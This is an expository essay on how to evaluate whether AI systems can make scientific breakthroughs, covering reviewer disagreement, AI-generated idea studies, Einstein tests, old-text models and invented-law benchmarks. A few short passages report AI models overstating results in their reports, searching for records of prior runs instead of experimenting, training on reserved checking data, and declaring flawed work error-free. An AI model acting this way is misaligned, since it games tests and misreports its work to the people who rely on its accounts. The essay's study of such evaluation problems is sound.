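Suppose one in 10,000 of an AI's ideas is a breakthrough. An examiner would have to look at about 30,000 ideas for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 100 ideas is almost no evidence against the AI, because that would happen 99% of the time. Comparing two systems takes even more ideas. If a second system has breakthroughs twice as often, the examiner needs about 235,000 ideas from each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

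Somebody also has to recognise the breakthroughs. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of them and only 1% of all other ideas. A million ideas contain 100 breakthroughs, and the judge accepts 95 of those along with 9,999 of the rest. Fewer than 1% of the accepted ideas are breakthroughs, even though the judge is very good. Adding more judges who make independent mistakes and requiring all of them to agree would help enormously:

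| Judges who must all accept | Breakthroughs accepted | Other ideas accepted | Share that are breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 3 | 86 | 1 | 99% |

Real judges would do much worse than this because they have read the same textbooks and share many blind spots, as copies of one AI model do.

An AI that produces fewer bad ideas isn't necessarily better at having great ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, consider a model that makes claims its training data neither settles nor rules out. If each claim has a probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is γ/(1 − γ). That means one falsehood per discovery when γ is 1/2, and 9,999 when γ is 1/10,000. An examiner who deducts a mark for every false idea will therefore favour systems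 that stick to safe ideas.

### How much judges disagree

The best evidence on disagreement comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2014 the organisers sent 10% of the submitted papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, later estimated in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that half the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for how strict each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

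*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, compared with an expected 35% if they had accepted papers at random. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about the best work. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but they had only three in common. Random choices would have produced about one match.

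*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another leading conference. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were 20 to 25%, with no clear trend, so the problem is not specific to NeurIPS or to one year.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with the citations papers had since received. Among accepted papers, there was practically no correlation (0.05). Among rejected papers, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which may explain part of the difference. But a search for breakthroughs has to distinguish between good ideas, and the scores were least informative among the accepted papers.

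Averaging more reviewers' scores would cancel out random disagreement but not a prejudice they share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals in a real grant competition. Across 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, highly novel proposals got lower scores. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that the European Research Council's selection process also penalised high-risk research.

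Giving novel projects lower scores could be fair if they fail more often. However, *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that patents were more likely to cite novel papers than comparable conventional ones. Reviewers may have been biased against novelty and held the novel papers to a higher standard, in which case we would expect the ones they accepted to do better later.

### Experiments on AI-generated research ideas

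In the best-known experiment on AI's research ideas, reviewers preferred the novel ones. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. An AI rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that the reviewers couldn't tell who had written them. On a 1-to-10 scale for novelty, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84.

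The comparison was between the AI's best ideas and human ideas that were not necessarily their writers' best. Most of the human writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that each person contributed one idea, while the AI's were the best of a large pool. The model produced 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct, and that number levelled off as it generated more. That model could not have made up for the rarity of breakthroughs just by producing more ideas.

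The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether they agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. The groups agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gave 66% for NeurIPS 2021, where reviewers could see the results of finished research.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones, chosen at random within each researcher's preferred topics. They spent about 100 hours on each. New reviewers scored the resulting papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from:

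| Average score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas fell significantly more than the human ones on all four scores. They ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. People also spent less time carrying out the AI's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ones, which might account for some of the fall.

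Excitement understandably fell when methods didn't work. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the researchers had changed only details of the experiments. The first reviewers may have been scoring how novel a proposal sounded rather than how novel it was, which would be a failure of construct validity. Scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, so reading a proposal was a poor substitute for trying it out.

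Trying out ideas takes far longer than reading them. Reading 30,000 ideas once, at half an hour each, would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Carrying them all out, at 100 hours each, would take about 1,500 years.

Some of the AI's ideas were not new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written proposals and papers, most of them produced with Si and colleagues' method. In 24% of cases, the experts found that the AI had copied a method or borrowed a large part of one, and the original authors confirmed it. The copies could be hard to spot. One proposal described a "resonance graph" where the original paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix". Si and colleagues had published this proposal as one of four examples, and their reviewers hadn't noticed the copying.

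Automatic checks didn't reliably detect disguised copies of existing papers. Gupta and Pruthi had an AI produce such copies, then ran them through automatic checkers. A language model identified 89% of the copies when it was given the original paper for comparison, but 51 to 69% when it had to search for the original itself. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies it received.

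Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume copying, and they didn't run the same search on human proposals, some of which would surely have failed it too. A matching method also doesn't always prove that the idea is old. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity cited no earlier papers, and its central equations matched those Lorentz had published the year before. A checker that compared only methods might have marked it as a copy.

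These experiments used a model from 2024. Newer models still often repeat known ideas when given only a short request for a novel one. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), an expert compared 30 ideas produced this way with 30 human ones, without knowing which were which, and judged none of the AI's ideas novel. But the study used only one expert, and a short request with no literature search or selection is a weak way to get ideas from a model.

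In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested current models under more realistic conditions. A model or a human expert received a problem in AI research and designed one experiment after another, while a separate AI did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the result of the best human attempt with less than half as much computing. Jaffe and Sherburn then had another AI search the literature and classify 540 of the models' solutions by how new they were. Most of the better solutions combined published components, and a few modified a published component. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions.

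A further 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs contained no inventions either. If all these attempts were independent, the models' rate of invention is probably below about one in 700, but it could still be one in 10,000. The models also didn't need to invent anything to beat the experts on these problems.

### Judging work above one's own level

A judge may be unable to recognise an idea better than any they could have had. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that it is "hard to distinguish the grades above your own", and asked whether the best physicist in ancient Greece could have imagined Newton. If everyone with a PhD seems brilliant to you, you can't tell which of them is exceptional. His evidence was his own impressions of people at conferences, but Roe had a similar problem with ordinary IQ tests, which couldn't separate people who answered every question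 correctly.

It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to find one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Roman Sauer could admire the AI's solutions although he hadn't found them himself. An idea is harder to judge when it has no quick test and judges would have to give up something they believe to accept it, as Poincaré would have had to do to accept special relativity.

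AI judges could read far more ideas than people can, but so far they don't judge novelty reliably. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested them on 1,381 ideas that experts had already rated. The AI judges gave reasons much like the experts' but often reached different verdicts. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI reviewers concentrate on technical correctness and focus less on novelty than experts do.

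In such tests, an AI judge is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the experts. This is reasonable while the experts are better judges. If an AI became better than the experts at recognising important ideas, its score would stop improving or even fall, and the test couldn't show why. The only way to tell who was right would be to see which ideas later proved important.

### Describing a discovery without giving it away

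Some philosophers have argued that nobody could write the answer key for a new idea in advance. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that we can't predict the growth of knowledge, because if we could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He thought this applied to machines too, since no predictor can work out its own future results before it reaches them. A faster computer might predict what a slower one will discover, but then the faster one has made the discovery first.

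Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. In the Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first person explains that it has a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents it. MacIntyre concluded that it makes no sense to predict a radically new concept, because you can't say what you are predicting without already having the concept.

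The argument is convincing about the content of a new idea, but people can still describe in advance what the idea has to achieve. By 1859 astronomers could have asked for a theory that explained the shift in Mercury's orbit, and judged general relativity by that requirement without having heard of curved space. The requirement would not have been enough, because the hypothetical planet Vulcan, which astronomers looked for and never found, would also have explained the shift. Nor could anyone set such a requirement for a discovery that answers a question no one has asked.

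An examiner who tests a model on a past discovery can mark the answer, but the question can give too much away. Asking whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time reveals the discovery. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity hides the answer but reveals the problem. Herbert Simon also revealed the problem when he gave his colleagues Planck's data over lunch. The examiner could instead provide the physics of 1907 and ask for an important idea, but the model might come up with a different one from the past discovery, and the examiner would have no answer key for it.

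### When a score becomes a target

A score can be a good measure until people or machines start trying to maximise it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. Just picking the highest scores causes some of the problem. Suppose half the variation in judges' scores reflects the quality of ideas and half is error. The idea with the highest score out of 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in score but only 2.3 in quality, because the judges probably overrated it.

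The way Si and colleagues selected proposals may have contributed to the losses in their second experiment. They picked the AI's best proposals from a large pool using a ranking model chosen for its ability to predict which papers a conference would accept. This would favour proposals that looked promising, whether or not they worked.

Training an AI on the scores creates a further problem, because the AI can learn to produce whatever the judges mistake for quality. People also adapt to how they are scored. *The geography of novel and atypical research* suggests that universities discourage novel research when they reward scientists for publishing many papers, since risky projects produce fewer of them. Dhar and colleagues warn that optimising for intelligence benchmarks could make scores a poorer guide to practical usefulness. In their comparison, the models that did best on the ARC puzzles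 weren't consistently the ones people preferred to use.

Examiners can make a score harder to exploit. Jaffe and Sherburn kept their tasks secret, measured the final results on data the models never saw, and searched every run for cheating. The most common violation they found was training on data reserved for checking progress, but none of the leading models' final submissions broke the rules. They also hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks. Both models then performed about half as well, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. A scientist with a new idea rarely has a score to guide them, so a benchmark that supplies one may exaggerate how well an AI would do without it.

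### What can be scored, and when

Mathematics avoids many of these problems. A computer can check a formal proof as soon as it exists, however strange its ideas are and whether or not the judges could have found it themselves. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) doubted that AI would make an indisputable breakthrough any time soon. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed seventeen months later. But the commentary also argued that correct results are easy to produce and interesting ones are hard to find. That still holds, because a proof checker will accept a theorem that nobody cares about. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis matters because people had already chosen the problem, so it is evidence of problem-solving but not of problem-finding.

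Experiments can also settle whether an idea works, as they did in TasteVal, but the researchers had chosen the problems there too. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. To measure that, examiners would have to let an AI choose its own questions, support the research, and see years later whether the answers had mattered. This would be expensive, but Popper's argument doesn't rule it out, because the examiners wouldn't have to describe the discovery beforehand.

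One clear case would be enough to show that AI can have a great idea of its own. A large sample is necessary only to establish how often AI has such ideas, or whether it has them more often than people do. Establishing Premise 2 requires comparing AI with people, because the premise is about where an AI stands on a scale.

If examiners waited for the results, the AI would be out of date before they came in. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would double more than sixteen times in five years. A reliable score for today's models would then be a poor guide to the models in use. Examiners could still use it to see which early judgements had been right, and so choose better judges.

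Examiners can save time by comparing an AI's ideas with research that has already been published. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) mentions a test called HindSight, which scores AI-generated ideas by later citation impact. Jaffe and Sherburn describe a similar approach, in which researchers match an AI's ideas to papers that became influential. This replaces judges' guesses with evidence of what happened, but it gives no credit for a good idea that no person ever had. It also works only if the model hasn't already read the papers.

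## Tests that withhold a known discovery

An idea is much easier to judge once scientists know how it turned out. An examiner can therefore withhold a famous discovery, and everything that came later, from an AI and see whether the AI makes the discovery itself. Wolf sketched such a test in a postscript to his essay, to find out whether a model with no exposure to the answer, or to the concepts behind it, would start generating the right questions. He left open how to hide the answer from a model trained on so much text, and hiding it has turned out to be the main difficulty.

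### The Einstein test

An Einstein test asks whether an AI that knows only what people knew before a discovery can make that discovery itself. The name goes back to a proposal of January 2025, and a fuller version from May 2026 describes a procedure:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training method to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, but it has no other source of information.
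3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the result. If the experiment wasn't possible, they say so.
5. The test ends when the system announces an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

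The proposal doesn't settle how much time and computing the system should get, or how many discoveries it has to make.

Step 3 is hard to carry out without giving away part of the discovery. For special relativity, the proposal suggests asking the system to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light. But time dilation was a consequence of the theory that nobody had observed in 1905, and physicists confirmed it only decades later. A system that is told about it at the start has already been given one of the theory's strangest results. The proposal warns against hints that seem important only in hindsight but includes one here, which shows how easy they are to overlook.

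Even an accurate summary of the old problems can give away part of the discovery. Suppose a hundred experimental results were puzzling physicists, and the discovery depended on noticing that three of them belonged together. An examiner who mentions only those three has already picked them out of 161,700 possible combinations, so the system doesn't have to.

The cutoff date also determines how much of the discovery is left to make. In the case of relativity, a few more years of text would give the system another large piece of the answer:

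| Last year of text | What the system would already have | What it would still have to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | The failure to detect the ether, and Lorentz's idea that moving objects shrink | The final equations of special relativity and Einstein's interpretation of them |
| 1904 | Lorentz's equations | Einstein's interpretation |
| 1906 | Special relativity | All of general relativity |
| 1910 | Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable | That gravity is curvature, and the equations for it |
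| 1913 | The idea of curvature, with the wrong equations | The right equations |

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving an AI everything people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it produces general relativity (recounted in Zhang, 2026, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*). Einstein published his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907, so the AI would already have it. A model might therefore pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy says language models can't make. A cutoff of 1906 would test that claim much better.

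### Models trained only on old text

The leading models can't take a true Einstein test, because they were all trained on text about relativity and nobody knows how to reliably remove knowledge from a model. Researchers have to train a new model on old text instead, and there isn't much of it. In *Machina Mirabilis*, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) written before 1900. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford used 260 billion tokens for Talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff. By comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, on about 36 trillion tokens.

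A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. By that rule, a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens, about 77 times as many as Talkie had. Developers could use a modern model to generate more text in the old style, but its training data covers later events, and knowledge of them could leak into the text it writes.

Hla tested whether GPT-1900 could arrive at quantum theory or relativity. When he gave it the results of historic experiments, its answers included the statement that light is made up of definite quantities of energy and the suggestion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Einstein proposed the first idea in 1905 and the second in 1907. Hla saw glimpses of intuition in the answers, but he considered the model too small for meaningful reasoning.

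His verdict seems right, and there are other reasons not to read much into the near misses. Hla chose which experiments to describe, knowing where they had led. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that Hla taught GPT-1900 to follow instructions using answers that modern language models had written freely. GPT-1900 could have picked up some modern physics from those answers. A single sentence resembling Einstein's is also much less than a theory, because Einstein used his theory to calculate things that physicists could measure.

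#### How to keep the future out

Luo and colleagues did more to prevent contamination when they built TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. They collected 54 billion tokens of English, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library, and removed web addresses, library stamps and notes by later editors. To teach the model to answer questions, they used only answers built from old documents. Apart from common words such as "the", every word in an answer had to come from the passage it was based on.

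They then checked for leaks in two ways. One was to measure how improbable the model found descriptions of 2,344 historical events, each with its year:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

For TypewriterLM, GPT-1900 and Talkie, surprise started to rise around the cutoff and was higher for later events, while for a modern model it stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence that the cutoffs are broadly real, but an average over many events can't rule out a few leaks.

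The other check was to ask the models about 1,744 of the events. The version of TypewriterLM with the most leaks gave correct information about 20.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.6% of those after it, or about seven of 1,168. However, this check misses leaked events that a model can't recall. If TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of the events in its training text, those seven suggest that the text included about 35 later events. Talkie recalled more and also leaked slightly more. It could name the American president of 1936.

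Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that had started before 1913 and continued for decades. The library's records listed only the starting date, so the filter let the later volumes through. This is a particular problem for an Einstein test, because scientific journals also run for decades, and a few pages from a 1920s volume could contain the whole answer.

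The corpus also has too little of the relevant physics. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of it, although some of the books are about science. It contains no German sources, and Planck and Einstein published their main papers in German. Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein test as a use for such models, but TypewriterLM would be poorly prepared for it.

#### Why failure proves little

Luo and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most have four options, so guessing would score about 25%:

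| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. The questions' modern wording may explain some of this. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate common-sense test in an older style, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM improved by about 4 percentage points, while the modern models got worse. Still, a model that struggles with school science can't be expected to work out relativity, so its failure is almost no evidence of what a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could do with the same material.

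Success would be much more informative than failure. If a small model with a clean cutoff derived special relativity from a neutral question, it would show that the discovery took far less ability than people think. The result would be so surprising that most researchers would first suspect that later physics had leaked into the training data, and at present that would probably be the correct explanation.

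### Disguising a discovery the model knows

Another approach is to disguise the discovery so that a modern model can't recognise it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions.

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that disguising the names makes a large difference. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters was given two explanations of the same observations. One kept the old picture, and the model had to pick the other, which reinterpreted it. The test used five episodes, three historical and two invented by the researchers. In one version, the model saw the usual names. In another, the researchers replaced every name with an arbitrary label but still reported how well each explanation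 fitted the data.

| Episode | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy, or dust that dims distant supernovae | 67% | 42% |
| Einstein's relativity, or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals, or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model did very well with names and no better than chance without them. Leaving out the data on fit as well made little difference, at 53%. The researchers concluded that on these episodes the model seemed to be recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations. Relativity was the exception because the model could recognize it from the factor γ, whatever letters stood for speed and time. Disguising relativity would therefore require disguising its algebra too, which might turn it into a different problem.

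Recall explains the results for the invented episodes less well. The model couldn't have read about them, yet it scored 83% with names and 25% without. Ordinary words such as "mass" or "clock" carry information about how things behave, and a physicist would also find a problem harder if all its quantities had meaningless labels. So the drop without names probably reflects both lost memories and lost meaning, and the test can't separate them. The test also used a fairly small model and twelve trials per episode. The model only had to recognise a reinterpretation that somebody else had written, which should be much easier than thinking of one.

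### Discoveries too recent to have been read

Wolf himself suggested testing with a recent discovery, which lets examiners use a strong model without disguising anything. In 2025 an AI system given only introductory information proposed a microbiology hypothesis that matched a human team's unpublished findings. But as in the Einstein test, people who introduce a problem they have already solved may reveal more than they intend.

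Epoch AI ran a more controlled test in October 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, which checks whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published and that the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a way for a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI expressed each result as a share of the human gain:

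share = (AI's result − starting result) / (human result − starting result)

If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, an AI that reached 51.5 would get 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15%. Claude Fable 5 got 2%, although the experiments cost thousands of dollars in computing. Both models wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were, so a person who relied on the reports would have misjudged the main thing the test measured.

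Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method, even though they already had information about it. Researchers had published the method only that January. Tests of this kind therefore stop being valid within months, so examiners need a steady supply of new discoveries.

The result is fairly strong evidence that these two models could not reliably invent a method this good on demand. It is weaker evidence that they were worse than human researchers, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and the comparison leaves out the many people who looked for a better training method and didn't find one. A typical expert with the same budget might also have achieved very little. With only one target, we can't tell whether the gap between 15% and 2% reflects a real difference between the models.

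#### Six days on somebody else's question

Much research has no number to improve, unlike Epoch AI's test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote it to review the agent's work. These researchers had spent months on the question, so they could judge the work better than an ordinary reviewer. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't find their answer online.

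Kirgis and colleagues ran this kind of test with two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for running experiments, and full access to the web. It did all the engineering without help and came up with research directions similar to the authors'. The authors still clearly rejected both of the agent's papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

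One author gave the agent 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark in any category, and the other gave it 2. The agent failed mostly in judging its own work. It tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect, and presented this as a discovery. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues had told it to get criticism from AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agent responded by adding caveats to its findings. It finished with hours to spare and less than half of the $3,000 spent. Both papers broke the conference's rules.

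Shockley's model of productivity includes recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and learning from criticism. In this model, excellent engineering can't make up for failures in these areas.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. But the sample is very small, and six days is much less than the months the authors had. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them, along with better software for the agents.

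Both tests told the AI what to work on. Epoch AI also designed its test so that there was something to find, which can be a hint if the agent knows it. In a test by Prime Intellect, agents were told this explicitly. They had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, starting from a method that took 3,290 steps, and were told that a better one existed. This kind of knowledge helps people too. Galileo built his first telescope in 1609 after hearing that somebody in the Netherlands had made one. Before a discovery, researchers can't be sure that there is anything to find, and they have to decide how long to keep looking.

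### Worlds with invented laws

An examiner can avoid contamination almost completely by inventing the laws of nature. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did this with a benchmark called Albert, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026). Albert has five simulated worlds, for physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and cause and effect. Each has about five rules, which differ from those on Earth. The AI has up to 24 hours to find the rules by running experiments with three to six simulated instruments. One copy of the model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiment.

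GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three rules in any of the other three worlds, and there were some rules that no model found. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most 18 of the roughly 25 rules. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months, and both models have since had several successors.

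These results count against the claim that language models can find only simple variations on rules they have read. But the scoring was generous, because Rowstron and Chadha counted each model's best attempt out of three in each world and didn't deduct points for false rules. Contamination also returned in another form when some agents in early runs looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so ARIA had to seal the runs off from one another.

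Zhang made the invented laws contradict what models have learned. In one of his worlds, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma) as in ordinary physics. A block there moves at full speed as soon as somebody pushes it and stops as soon as they let go. The model read twelve everyday descriptions of such events and had to infer the rules without using words such as "velocity", "mass" or "energy". It then restated the rules precisely, used them to make predictions, and checked its own work for errors. Each step took place in a fresh session, so the model had only its written answers to build on.

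A second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is high up. This theory appears many times in models' training data, nearly always described as wrong. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity lost 1% of its value each second. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tried every world five times. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in each of the first two worlds and none in the third.

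The strict pass mark understates what the models could do. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found correct rules and made correct predictions in all five attempts, but failed three of them because its lists of rules were repetitive or poorly organised. If we count only whether the physics was right, the three models would have passed 9 of 15 attempts. Gemini made a more serious error in four of its five attempts, putting the familiar F = ma back into a world where the observations contradicted it.

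In Decay World, the models almost always correctly predicted whether something would increase or decrease, but they often calculated the amount with ordinary physics. In every world, when the models reviewed their own flawed attempts, they reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time.

This is direct evidence on Wolf's complaint that models can't go against their training data. They sometimes can, even on something as basic as force, but in these tests they often reverted to what they had learned in training. Copernicus's problem was still harder in one respect, because most of what he saw in the sky was compatible with a stationary Earth. Zhang's descriptions openly contradict Newton, so anybody who takes them seriously has to look for other rules.

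People who design invented worlds also make sure that the rules are few and that the available instruments or descriptions are enough to find them. Planck and Einstein couldn't know that their problems could be solved in their lifetimes, or that a handful of rules would be enough.

### Questions that later research took up

The tests so far gave the system a problem to solve. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether a system could choose good questions, the ability Wolf considers most important. Mao collected 2,512 papers from before 2021 on the atmospheres of planets around other stars. A language model extracted the main claims from 100 of them, and a program looked for pairs of claims that might conflict. A human expert checked the 16 most promising pairs and found only one real contradiction. The system produced ten questions from these pairs and from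 some claims that rested on a single dataset.

Mao then compared the questions with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026. According to an AI judge, later researchers had answered two of the questions, partly addressed seven, and asked the last one themselves without answering it. The most impressive question was whether the planet HD 209458 b had as little water as a 2017 paper had reported, or whether the method of analysis had produced the low figure. By 2025, new analyses had found a normal amount of water.

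Mao gives several reasons for caution about the success rate of ten out of ten. The questions were about planets that astronomers already observed often, and he had collected the later papers by searching for those same planets. Some of the questions may have been obvious to everyone in the field. He also hadn't compared them with a simple alternative, such as questions taken from the "future work" sections of old review articles. If those had succeeded equally often, the system would have shown little ability to find problems.

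Hindsight could also have influenced the questions. Mao included papers only up to the end of 2020, but the human expert was working in 2026, and the language model may well have been trained on later research. The expert rewrote three questions, and the model helped to rank them by importance. One question asks whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed predictions made before its launch. The telescope was launched in December 2021, so nobody could have asked the question in that form at the end of 2020.

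A model trained only on text up to 2020 would remove part of the problem. Luo and colleagues mention several families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, but the largest has 4 billion parameters. If one of those models asked poor questions, we would again not know whether the cause was its small size or a more general weakness of AI.
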